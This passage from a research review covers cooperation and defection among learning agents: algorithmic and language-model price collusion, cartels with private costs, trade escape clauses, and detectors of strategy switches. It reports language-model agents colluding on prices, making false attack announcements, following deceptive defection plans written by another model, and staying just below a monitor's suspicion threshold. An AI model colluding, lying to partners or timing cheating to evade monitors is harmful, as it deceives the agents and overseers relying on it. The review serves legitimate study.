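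When only one seller could see demand, patient sellers earned 4.2 per cent less profit than when both could, and less patient sellers earned 43.2 per cent less. The informed seller earned no more than its rival. The less patient sellers earned 1.92 on average, close to the 1.875 each would earn if both always charged 0.5, so nearly all of these pairs had fallen to the lowest price above cost. They had lost both the high price in slumps and the flexible price in booms.

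According to Ye, the collapse happens because the uninformed seller mistakes the other's lower price during booms for a deviation and retaliates with low prices of its own. Varying the price with demand is then no longer profitable, the price war spreads to slumps, and the informed seller ends up charging the same low price all the time.

The uninformed seller would have had trouble learning whether there was a boom even with a better memory. When both sellers charge the same price, it can infer this from its own sales. But once its rival undercuts it, it sells nothing in either a boom or a slump, so its sales no longer show whether a change in demand might justify the price cut.

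Ye's explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the sellers' final outcomes. The paper does not trace the price wars as they happened, and it reports no deviation test for the one-sided case. The final profits would also fit defection. An informed seller can learn when a cut is worth most, and if it undercuts in booms to take the whole market, the other seller has good reason to retaliate. Even a cut that would have been normal between two informed sellers does the same damage here, because both keep customers at a low boom price only if both charge it. The uninformed seller loses the same profit in either case, and its table records only which prices have been profitable after which earlier prices, not the reason for a cut.

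When both sellers can see demand, they can lower their prices in the same period, so neither loses its customers or has anything to retaliate against. The temptation to cheat remains, as the deviation test at 0.76 showed. The trouble came when only one seller could see demand, so hiding it from both is also a remedy. In the paper's results, sellers earned slightly more when neither could see demand than when both could, although Ye's text describes shared sight as the better outcome for them.

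So if neither seller's algorithm sees demand, a less patient seller would lose by adopting one that does. Its profit would fall from 3.63 to 1.92 once both sellers had adjusted. If it already had such an algorithm, it would gain if its rival adopted one too. Customers would prefer that the rival not adopt one, since they benefit from the price war.

These results come from a simple market with two sellers, two levels of demand, and tables small enough to fill in by trial and error. The sellers know the odds of a boom, which real firms can only estimate. Every customer leaves for the cheaper seller, so each price cut does as much harm as possible to the other seller. If some customers stayed, the uninformed seller would lose less and could learn something about demand from its remaining sales. Ye's sellers were also trained with alternating booms and slumps, so the experiment did not test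 how an established arrangement holds up under a change that was absent from training.

### When neither firm can see demand or the other's conduct

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, gave firms even less information. They put two Q-learning firms in a version of Green and Porter's market, where firms see only the price. The price equals a demand level, randomly 290 or 310, minus the firms' total output. Each firm would produce 75 under perfect collusion and 100 under ordinary competition. If both produce 75 when demand is low, the price is 140. The price is also 140 if demand is high and one firm produces 75 while the other secretly produces 95.

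The firms learned to increase output after a low price, whatever had caused it. A fall in demand therefore set off a price war even when no firm had defected, as in Green and Porter's theory. But these firms remembered only the last price, so they could not count how long a war had lasted. Instead, the punishment faded until the war ended, because each firm raised its output by little enough that the price partly recovered, which made the next response milder.

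Despite mistaken punishment, the firms still captured 76 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, compared with 80 per cent for firms that faced the same random demand but could see each other's output. That comparison understates the profit lost to poor information, because a table based on price alone is smaller and worked better than the larger one when demand was constant. Allowing for this, Calzolari and colleagues put the loss at about 9 percentage points. With demand varying between 250 and 350, the same calculation gives about 18.

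These losses are far smaller than those of Ye's less patient sellers. Patience explains much of the gap, since the discount factor here was 0.95 and Ye's one-sided market also did fairly well at 0.96. It probably also helps that both firms see the same low price and respond together, so neither has to work out why the other changed its behaviour.

Demand shocks that tended to persist did not hurt the firms, which captured 87 per cent of the extra profit, but the firms had trained with such shocks from the start. A change of partner was more disruptive. When Calzolari and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the share fell from about 75 per cent to 40 per cent, then recovered to more than 60 per cent within a few thousand periods. Much of what an algorithm had learned about cooperating applied only to its old partner. A newly paired algorithm could therefore look like a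 defector while following the same strategy that had sustained cooperation with its old partner.

### Sellers built on language models

Language models need no such training, and some companies have begun to use them for pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. The models soon charged well above the competitive price, and their prices were consistent with a strategy of responding to a rival's low price by charging low prices for several periods. When Fish and colleagues reset a run and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the model set a higher price.

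They report that prices also stayed high when noise was added and when a newer model, GPT-5.2, was used. But a high average price does not show whether the models could distinguish noise from undercutting, because the models may have been slow to retaliate against either.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) ran 30-round games between two GPT-5.2 sellers while customers' price sensitivity drifted. After each set of games, a language model rewrote the sellers' shared instructions. The new instructions told them to watch for shifts in the market, track their price relative to the competitor's, and wait for at least two observations before concluding that conditions had changed. Prices became steadier, though waiting for a second observation may let a rival undercut the seller once without a response. Tian did not run the same games without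 the drift, so it is unclear whether the changing market produced these rules.

Other experiments from 2026 changed the sellers or the rules rather than demand or cost. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets of four sellers with models from four companies. Four copies of a small Claude model captured 79 per cent of the available gain from collusion, while four copies of a small DeepSeek model captured 24 per cent, so one model's behaviour is a poor baseline for judging another's. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that prices also depended on the information the models received. Models that set a price every period from a full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while models that worked from periodic summaries of their own profits moved towards competition.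 *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reused the market from Fish and colleagues to test remedies such as warnings and expected damages.

None of these designs shows a change in demand to one seller and hides it from the other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, keeping demand fixed but hiding one seller's past prices from the other. Two DeepSeek sellers charged 22 per cent above the competitive level when both could see each other's prices, and 7 per cent above it when only one could. With GPT-5-mini, the figure fell from 57 per cent to 42 per cent.

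In a typical DeepSeek run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. The run included no legitimate change that anyone could have mistaken for defection. In its written reasoning, the informed seller noted that its rival's price never moved and gave that as a reason to undercut it.

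## False excuses when only one agent can see the shock

Ye's informed seller knew when demand was high, and its rival did not. If the two could have talked, the informed seller could have explained that it had cut its price because of a boom. But it would want its rival to believe that after any price cut, so the rival would learn nothing from the explanation. When only one agent can see its conditions, it can blame a shock for anything it does, even if the others see all its actions.

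Economists call a problem hidden action when others cannot see what an agent did, and hidden information when they can see what it did but not the conditions it was responding to. The firms in Green and Porter's model faced hidden action, since they saw the market price but not one another's output. Hidden information is different because more monitoring of the agent's actions does not help. If a skipper lands 10 tons instead of 6 and blames a month lost to repairs, the others can weigh the catch, but that will not show whether the engine broke down.

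### A cartel whose members alone know their costs

In the model of Athey and colleagues, each firm's production cost changes at random every period, and only that firm sees it. The firms then set prices, which all of them see afterwards, and customers buy from the cheapest seller. The cartel earns most if the firm with the lowest cost makes the sale. It could arrange this with a rule that lets a firm charge a little less when its cost is low. But a firm with a high cost can also charge the lower price to win the sale, in effect falsely claiming that its cost is low.

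When a rule sets prices by cost level, a firm can cheat by charging a price that the rule does not allow at any level. Its rivals then know that it has cheated, and if the firm is patient, the threat of a price war deters it. A high-cost firm can also cheat by charging the price meant for a low-cost firm. Its rivals cannot tell this from honest behaviour, so they can deter it only by making low prices less profitable for everyone, including firms whose costs really are low.

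Suppose two firms compete to sell one unit per period to customers who will pay at most 10. Each firm's cost is either 2 or 6, with equal odds. Under the rule, a firm charges 10 when its cost is 6 and slightly less when its cost is 2. An honest high-cost firm sells only when its rival's cost is also high, and the two then split the market. It sells a quarter of a unit on average at a profit of 4 per unit, so it earns 1. If it instead charges the lower price as if its cost were 2, it sells the whole unit against a high-cost rival and half against a low-cost one, or three quarters of a unit on average. It then earns almost 3, so lying gains it almost 2.

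The cartel can remove this gain by reducing the low price. A high-cost firm that charges $p$ earns $\tfrac{3}{4}(p-6)$, which exceeds the honest profit of 1 whenever $p$ is above 7.33. The low price can therefore be at most 7.33, and at that price an honest low-cost firm earns 4 instead of 6. The cartel would do no better by keeping the low price near 10 and fighting price wars after firms charge it. To deter false claims, those wars would have to cost a firm 2 on average each time it charged the low price, and an honest low-cost firm would lose the same amount.

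The other option is a rigid rule under which both firms always charge 10 and split the market. Any lower price is a breach, whatever excuse the firm gives.

| Rule | Profit when cost is 2 | Profit when cost is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price for low costs, if everyone could see costs | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Lower price for low costs, with false claims deterred | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always 10 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |

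So the firms do better by ignoring excuses than by listening to them. The rigid rule still wastes money, because in half of all periods one firm's cost is 2 and the other's is 6, yet each makes half the unit. In those periods, the high-cost firm's half costs 2 more than it would if the low-cost firm made it. Averaged over all periods and split between the two firms, the loss is 0.5 per firm per period, which accounts for the gap between 3.0 and 3.5.

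The rigid rule does not always earn more. If customers would pay only 7, a high-cost firm would have a margin of just 1, so keeping it in the market would be worth little. The flexible rule would then earn 1.75 per firm and the rigid rule 1.5. In this example, the two rules earn the same when the maximum price is 8.

Athey and colleagues mostly study a continuous range of costs, where full flexibility does even worse. They prove that if the price always rises with cost, the cartel can earn no more than firms that compete normally. For patient firms and many common distributions of costs, the best rule that treats all firms alike is to always charge the most customers will pay. With two firms, costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a maximum price of 1, each firm earns 1/4 under this fixed price and 1/6 under competition. If everyone could see costs, each could earn 1/3.

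A rigid rule can still respond to shocks that everyone sees. Athey and colleagues mention a European cartel of cartonboard producers that kept its members' market shares stable but changed the common price every six months as demand changed. In their model, letting the firms discuss their costs would not improve the outcome, because a firm can report a false cost as easily as a true one.

A rigid rule works only if firms are patient. In the two-cost example, a low-cost firm can double its profit from 4 to 8 by undercutting a price of 10. If an obvious breach ends the cartel for good, each firm then earns an average of 1 per period instead of 3. The firm therefore keeps to the price only if its discount factor is at least two thirds. The flexible rule works with a discount factor as low as about 0.47, because a low-cost firm is already allowed a low price and gains less by cutting it further.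 A less patient cartel may have to tolerate some price cuts whose justification it cannot verify. Athey and colleagues compare this tolerance to an escape clause in a treaty.

A cartel that tracks individual firms can instead adjust their future market shares. Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, study schemes in which a high-cost firm gives up sales now and can expect a larger market share later. In the example, a firm that claims a low cost would lose later sales worth 2 to its rival, so a high-cost firm would gain nothing by lying. Unlike a price war, this shift in sales destroys no profit, because the rival gains what the claimant gives up. Athey and Bagwell prove that when costs take only a few values, firms that are patient enough can earn as much as they would if everyone could see each other's costs.

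### Excuses that cost something to use

Many trade agreements contain escape clauses, which let a government raise a tariff temporarily without breaking the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) ask how large the penalty for using such a clause should be. In their model, domestic firms press each government for protection from imports, and the pressure varies unpredictably. Each government knows how much pressure it faces but not how much the other faces. It can comply, raise its tariff and openly accept a penalty $k$, or raise its tariff without accepting the penalty, which ends cooperation permanently.

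Let $B$ be what the government gains this period by raising its tariff, and let $K$ be the penalty at which it is indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and leaving. If the actual penalty $k$ is no more than $K$, the government complies when $B$ is below $k$ and pays when $B$ is higher. If $k$ exceeds $K$, it never pays, and the agreement collapses the first time $B$ exceeds $K$. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause so often that they hardly cooperate.

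Nobody has to check whether the pressure was real. The other government only needs to know that the penalty was paid, and an international institution can tell it that. For the price to separate true claims from false ones, breaking the usual limit must be worth more to an agent that has really suffered a shock:

$$B_{\text{false}} < k \le B_{\text{true}}, \qquad k \le K.$$

Suppose a skipper on the lake lost a month to repairs and needs four extra tons to meet a loan payment. This skipper values the extra catch as highly as 10 tons next month, while a skipper who invented the repairs values it at 4. Taking it lowers the group's next catch by eight tons, or 1.6 tons per boat, so the honest skipper gains the equivalent of 8.4 tons and the dishonest one 2.4. If the group sets a charge between those figures, taken from next month's catch, only the honest skipper would claim to have had repairs,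 as long as that skipper would rather accept the charge than leave the arrangement. A charge of 6.4 tons would also repay the other four boats in full. Both skippers would claim repairs if the charge were 2 tons, but neither would at 9 tons, and the honest skipper would then have to miss the loan payment or break the agreement.

However, the price only shows how much an agent wants to exceed the limit. A skipper with a sound engine and an unusually generous buyer might also value the four tons at 10, and would pay. If opportunists tend to gain more than honest claimants, no price can screen them out while still letting honest claimants exceed the limit. The other boats would at least receive compensation. Rosendorff and Milner compare their argument to the legal theory of efficient breach, which holds that breaking a contract and paying damages is sometimes better than keeping it.

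Governments have excused trade barriers far more often under rules that required no compensation than under rules that did. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used this clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. Antidumping rules required no compensation because governments using them accused the exporter of trading unfairly. The figures fit the theory, but the escape clause also required stronger proof of injury, and the counts do not show how many claims in either group were true.

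Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show why a free escape clause is worthless when only the government knows how much pressure it faces. WTO commitments set a ceiling on a tariff, and an escape clause provides a higher ceiling for exceptional times. If claiming exceptional times costs nothing, any government that wants a tariff above the normal ceiling will claim them, so only the higher ceiling matters. To keep claims honest, a payment $T$ has to satisfy

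$$W(\gamma,\gamma) - T(\gamma) \ \ge\ W(\hat{\gamma},\gamma) - T(\hat{\gamma})$$

for every true level of pressure $\gamma$ and every level $\hat{\gamma}$ that the government might claim instead. Here $W(\hat{\gamma},\gamma)$ is the government's welfare when it claims $\hat{\gamma}$ and sets the tariff that goes with that claim. Rosendorff and Milner's penalty was a fixed amount, but here the payment rises with the pressure claimed. Bagwell and Staiger prove that sufficiently patient governments can then reach the tariffs that are best for both countries together.

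A rule can also discourage false excuses without requiring a payment, by limiting how soon an agent can make another. After a government has used the WTO's escape clause to protect an industry, it must wait as long as the protection lasted before protecting that industry again. Bagwell and Staiger model a simpler rule under which a government cannot use the clause twice in a row, so a government that makes a false claim cannot make a true one next time. They prove that a rule like this can benefit patient governments, at least when the clause raises the ceiling only slightly and all levels of pressure are equally likely.

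A waiting period would do little to deter an agent that cares only about the present, and it would be harsh on an honest agent that suffered two shocks in a row. Long runs of bad luck are unlikely in Bagwell and Staiger's model because the pressure is drawn afresh each period, but a changing environment may well produce them. Another option is to investigate the agent's claim. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the WTO may have meant to rely more on investigation when it strengthened its system for settling disputes.

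### Language models whose announcements did not match their actions

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) looked for false statements in a game played by 20 copies of GPT-5-mini. Each agent built up industry and armed forces and could attack one neighbour per turn, for up to 40 turns. Industry and arms depleted a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The agents had been told, falsely, that they could regenerate it. In some versions, each agent also announced whom it would attack next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did.

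When agents had no permission to lie, 44 per cent of their announcements did not match their next action. When the instructions allowed lying, the figure rose to 65 per cent. Most mismatches were bluffs, where the agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, where it attacked a different neighbour. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17 to 34 per cent of announcements. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only about 0.4 to 2 per cent. These broken promises became rarer when agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, though the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed.

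The 44 per cent figure probably overstates deliberate lying, because Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch as a lie. An agent might sensibly call off an announced attack because its neighbour has since armed itself. Using the announcement as a baseline therefore risks the same mistake as using last year's catch. The low rate of broken peace promises is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of all announcements, not just promises of peace.

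The study is limited as evidence about false excuses because the agents announced what they would do next and did not report private conditions, and no sudden shock hit the game partway through. In a separate test, Bhandary and colleagues told the agents each turn how much of the biosphere was left. When the biosphere started out small, this information reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per run, so knowing that the resource was running out did not make the agents more aggressive, though there were only five runs per condition.

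### Agents instructed to defect

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, instructed agents to defect and measured the damage. They used the simulation from Piatti and colleagues, with four agents and up to 12 rounds, and gave one agent an uncooperative strategy. They tested six:

- **Greedy exploitation:** taking more than a fair share.
- **Strategic deception:** making cooperative promises while planning to defect.
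- **Threat:** using threats to make the others give way.
- **Punishment:** harming agents that break the rules, even at a cost to oneself.
- **First-mover advantage:** acting early to leave the others with worse options.
- **Panic buying:** defecting early for fear that the others will.

For each strategy, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote five plans that specified a catch and a message for every round. It rejected any that broke the game's rules or did not fit the strategy, then scored the rest on fit, the agent's expected gain, the persuasiveness of the messages, and how hard they would be to detect. The defecting agent followed the highest-scoring plan, which Claude revised after each round. People who read the conversations recognised the intended strategy in 29 of 30 runs.

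The table gives averages across the six strategies. Overuse is the share of catches above the sustainable limit.

| Model | Rounds survived, no instructed defector | Rounds survived, one instructed defector | Overuse, no instructed defector | Overuse, one instructed defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
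| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Only the two GPT models, out of six, kept the system perfectly stable when acting as cooperative agents, although the paper's abstract reports this result for cooperative agents in general. The other four overused the resource without being told to defect. Much of this overuse was probably miscalculation, as in Piatti and colleagues' experiments. A monitor that treated every excessive catch as defection would have flagged a third of the catches by supposedly cooperative Llama 3.3 70B agents.

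In the fishery, greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage caused the fastest collapses. The resource lasted longer when agents used strategic deception, and longest when they used punishment, because punishers did nothing harmful until another agent exceeded the limit. In one sample plan, once any agent takes more than 8 units, the punisher takes 40 in every remaining round. It would do the same if that agent had exceeded the limit because of a real emergency. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested defences based on language models, which detected some of the strategies but largely missed others.

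Of the six strategies, panic buying is the closest to defection timed to a shock, because a plan could tell the agent to start overfishing once the stock fell below a set level. But Kulshreshtha and colleagues had Claude write that trigger into the plan, and the stock fell because of the agents' own catches. The agents were following instructions in all six strategies, including when they lied. The false announcements in Bhandary and colleagues' game and the weaker models' overuse arose without such instructions.

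Neither experiment found agents timing a defection to a shock. The experiments also couldn't test whether agents would invent a shock as an excuse, because no agent had private conditions to report. A direct test could disable one boat's engine in half the runs, tell only that boat's agent, and let the agent request a larger catch in every run. In the other half, any request that blamed engine trouble would be false. Repeating the test with different prices for a request would show whether a higher price deterred false claims more than true ones.

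## Opponent models that notice a switch and try to explain it

Agents often send no messages, or send untrustworthy ones, so an observer has to rely on their behaviour. An opponent model is what one agent uses to predict another's behaviour, whether the two are rivals or partners. When its predictions start to fail, the other agent has probably changed what it does. Researchers have written programs that detect such a switch, some within three or four rounds. But most of these researchers wanted to win games, which only requires knowing what the other agent does now. Judging whether the switch was a breach also requires knowing why it happened.

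### Comparing two models of the same agent

One way to detect a switch is to model the other agent twice and check whether the models agree. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that does this, called MDP-CL. The agent first acts at random for a fixed number of rounds, called the window, and records how the other agent responds. From this record it builds a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations and gives, for each action in each situation, the chance of each next situation and the reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two agents' last moves can define the situation, which gives four possibilities.

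The agent works out the best way to play against this model and starts playing that way. Meanwhile, it builds a second model from the rounds that follow. At the end of each later window, it measures the distance between the two models. If the distance exceeds a set threshold, it discards both and goes back to random moves.

The agent's own play can hide a switch from this comparison. Suppose the other player uses Bully, a strategy that always defects. With the usual payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the best reply is to defect, so both players defect every round. If the other player then changes to tit-for-tat, the agent sees no change, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. The agent keeps earning 1 per round when it could earn 3. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing.

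To find out whether a Bully has switched to tit-for-tat, the agent has to cooperate once. It loses one point if the other player is still a Bully, and gains two extra points in every later round if the other player has switched. So an agent that punishes a defector in every round cannot discover that the defector is ready to cooperate again.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' remedy is to keep exploring even after the agent has learned a good reply. Their program, R-max#, looks for actions that the agent has not tried in a given situation for a long time and resets their estimated reward to the highest possible value, so the agent tries them again. The researchers warn that an exploratory move can itself cause the other player to switch strategies. Between two cooperating agents, such a move would be a defection, so checking on a partner this way could look like a breach.

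### Counting wrong predictions

DriftER, short for "drift based on error rate", needs only one model. In each round it predicts the next situation, records whether the prediction was right, and calculates the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate. While the other agent keeps to one strategy, this upper end tends to fall as data accumulate. If it rises several rounds in a row, DriftER treats this as a switch in strategy and learns a new model.

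The error rate can also rise because the other agent is exploring or has made a mistake, so the required number of rises matters. In *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) assume that such odd moves occur with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each round. If the moves are independent, the chance of $n$ in a row is at most $\varepsilon^n$, and keeping this below a small number $\delta$ requires

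$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\log \delta}{\log \varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.001, three odd moves in a row are enough. They prove that with a run length of this order, DriftER detects a switch with probability $1-\delta$. But a long game has many chances for a false alarm. If one move in ten is odd even without a switch, a run of three would occur about once in 1,100 rounds, and a run of five about once in 110,000.

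This arithmetic no longer holds after a shock, because the surprises are no longer independent. If a model has learned that a boat lands 10 tons a month, and the boat cuts to 6 because the lake's capacity has fallen, every later prediction is wrong. DriftER will almost certainly raise an alarm, which is correct in that the catch has changed. It then learns to predict 6 tons, but it never compares either figure with what the boats agreed.

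*Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) compared the two programs in Power TAC, a simulated energy market. A rival buyer bid up to 20 for energy, then raised its limit to 34 at timeslot 100 of 250. The learning agent could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so three of its bids beat the rival before the switch and only one did afterwards.

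Over ten runs, DriftER took 33.2 timeslots on average to detect the switch, and MDP-CL took 85.0. MDP-CL was slower partly because it compared models only every 25 timeslots. DriftER's advantage in profit was less clear. With some noise in the rival's bids, the two programs earned about the same, though the rival earned about a third more against MDP-CL than against DriftER.

The rival might have raised its limit because cold weather increased its customers' demand, or because it wanted to force the other buyer out. A buyer that wants energy should bid 35 in either case, so a program that maximises profit has no reason to find out why the limit rose.

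### Recognising a known strategy

DriftER and MDP-CL both forget what they knew after a switch and learn again from nothing. BPR+ instead keeps a library of strategies that it has met before, with the best reply to each and the rewards that each reply usually brings. In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) update the probability of each strategy by Bayes' rule:

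$$\beta_t(\tau) = \frac{P(\sigma_t \mid \tau, \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\sigma_t \mid \tau', \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau')}$$

Here $\beta_t(\tau)$ is the probability that the other player is using strategy $\tau$, $\pi_t$ is the agent's own policy, and $\sigma_t$ is what it has just observed, such as its reward. A strategy gains probability if it made the observation more likely than the alternatives did. BPR+ keeps every probability above zero so that it can recognise a strategy that the other player drops and later resumes. If recent rewards are improbable under every strategy in the library, BPR+ learns a new one.

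In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, BPR+ recognised a Bully in three rounds and took about three to detect a switch from tit-for-tat to Bully. A version of MDP-CL that knew the same strategies took more than 30 to detect that switch. The opposite switch, from Bully to tit-for-tat, was harder for BPR+ to detect because of shadowing. Over 100 rounds with the switch in the middle, a player that reacted at once would have earned 2.0 per round. BPR+ earned 0.99 without extra exploration, which means it almost never detected the switch, and 1.67 with extra exploration.

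BPR+ sometimes confused Pavlov with tit-for-tat, but lost nothing by doing so. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, so it behaves exactly like tit-for-tat as long as both players cooperate.

The confusion would matter if the agent defected once by accident and then went back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat would retaliate once and then cooperate again. Pavlov would also retaliate, but because it defects whenever the players' previous moves differed, it would keep defecting until the agent defected as well. An agent that believed its partner was playing tit-for-tat would conclude that the partner had switched to a hostile strategy, when it had been playing Pavlov all along.

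### Other agents that reason, and other agents that hold still

Some opponents also try to recognise the agent's strategy. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) introduced Bayes-ToMoP for this case in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*. It keeps one belief about the opponent's strategy and another about what the opponent expects the agent to do. It predicts the opponent's best reply to that expectation, and relies less on this prediction when the agent's win rate falls.

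In a simple soccer game, earlier Bayesian programs such as BPR+ won 50 per cent of the time against an opponent that reasoned as they did, while Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8 per cent. When the opponent switched at random between fixed plans, Bayes-ToMoP won slightly less often than the earlier programs, 98.2 per cent of the time compared with 99.4. But it calculates the opponent's reward as the opposite of its own, which is valid in soccer but not for boats that all gain from a healthy lake.

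*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes OPS-DeMo, a program that uses actions but not rewards. When the other agent takes an action to which its supposed policy gives probability $p$, the program adds an error of $1-p$ to a running total. The total also decays, because even an agent that follows the policy produces some error. The decay must account for the average error of an agent that follows the policy and the average error of one that does not.

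Suppose a boat's policy is to land 6 tons in 90 per cent of months and 10 tons in the rest. Following it gives an average error of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Mridul and colleagues assume that a boat that has dropped the policy is equally likely to take any action, which gives an average error of 0.5, but an opportunist has no reason to behave like that. If the decay were halfway between these two averages, at 0.34 per month, a boat could land 10 tons in almost 30 per cent of months, three times its usual rate, and its errors would not build up. Like Stigler's price-cutting seller, it would stay just below the level that arouses suspicion.

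All five programs assume that the other agent's policy stays the same between switches. MDP-CL, DriftER, BPR+ and Bayes-ToMoP also need it to stay the same while they learn a new model. OPS-DeMo assumes occasional switches among a fixed set of policies, and DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm also handles agents that switch between several stationary policies. But an agent that learns may change its policy a little in every round. If a boat steadily lowers its catch from 10 tons to 6 over eight months, a model built from those months would predict about 8 tons, which the boat landed only briefly, midway through the decline. The boat didn't switch on any particular date, so there are no two strategies to compare.

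### Why a switch does not reveal its cause

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants, what it believes, how it learns and what environment it faces, and a change in any of these can produce the same act. Suppose a player who has cooperated for years in the prisoner's dilemma defects. Its environment may have changed so that a lone defector now gains more, or the payoffs may be the same and the player may have become less patient. It may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that its partner is about to defect, or it may be exploring. Even a program that detected the switch perfectly could not tell these four cases apart by detection alone.

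Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from what it does, and its researchers recognised early that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Less trivial cases are just as ambiguous. A skipper who lands exactly 6 tons may care about next year's catch, fear a fine, or like keeping to rules.

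Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that the problem is worse if the agent may also plan badly. A skipper who wants fish and always chooses the best option behaves exactly like one who hates fish and always chooses the worst. In symbols, if a planner $p$ turns a reward $R$ into behaviour by maximising it, and $q$ does so by minimising, then

$$p(R) = q(-R).$$

The two skippers act alike on every lake, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this either. An observer has to assume something about how agents plan before inferring what they want from their behaviour.

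Amin and Singh (2016) partly answered this problem by showing that if an agent plans well, an observer who watches it in several suitably chosen environments can work out its rewards, except for their scale and a constant added to all of them. On the lake, a single month with the stock at 60 tons is enough to tell whether a boat takes a tenth of the stock or a fixed ten tons. So a shock makes a boat's old record a poor baseline, but it also provides evidence that was unavailable in the good years.

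This reply again assumes that the other agent stays fixed, this time by assuming that its goals are the same in each environment. If a boat's goals may have changed when the lake did, the observer can no longer use the boat's behavior in the second environment to infer what its goals were in the first.

When the other agent is a program, an observer might read its code instead of inferring its policy from its actions. Game theorists have studied programs that do this, such as FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But most learning agents are neural networks, and a reader can learn very little from their millions of numerical parameters. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore had language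 models write policies as source code and revise them in response to the other agent's code. They report that this method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task.

Agents that could read a boat's code would not need to wait for a shock to learn whether it catches a fixed amount or a share of the stock. But a rule such as "land 10 tons if the engine failed last month" would still depend on a report from the engine, which they could not verify from the code.

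### Models that expect the other agent to learn

A model can try to predict how the other agent will change instead of waiting for a switch. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) presents LeMOL, a model built to do this. One neural network summarises each episode (one complete play of the game), and a second uses the summaries to update a running description of the opponent. LeMOL predicts the opponent's next action from that description and the current game. Davies and colleagues trained it on full records of an opponent's learning, from its early attempts until its play had settled.

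They tested LeMOL in Keep-Away, where a defender tries to keep an attacker away from a goal without knowing which of two landmarks is the goal. Tracking how the opponent learns made the predictions more accurate and more stable than in a version without that part, and the defender played better. LeMOL still assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed within each episode, but it allows the policy to change after every episode, whereas the switch detectors assume long stable periods.

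LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") also takes account of how the other agent learns. An agent using it chooses changes to its own policy partly for their effect on what the other agent will learn next. According to Mridul and colleagues, LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, and it is poorly suited to sudden changes of policy.

A model of this kind raises fewer false alarms about an honest learner. If boats usually take three months to adjust to a smaller lake, the model predicts a catch of 8 tons in the second month, so that catch needs no explanation. But a boat that overfishes by a little more each month may be just as predictable. The model would never signal a problem, because an accurate forecast doesn't show that the arrangement permits the catch.

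*The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examines a related failure in monitors that look for a rise in a model's errors. If the model adapts quickly, its errors soon disappear, possibly before the monitor registers enough of them to detect the change. In one test, a monitor detected every change when paired with a model that did not adapt, but that model's accuracy after a change was about 24 percentage points lower. An observer could avoid choosing between detection and accuracy by keeping two models. One would adapt and predict the next catch, while the other would stay fixed to the agreed rule and measure how far the catch departs from it.

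### A predictor that treats harm as defection

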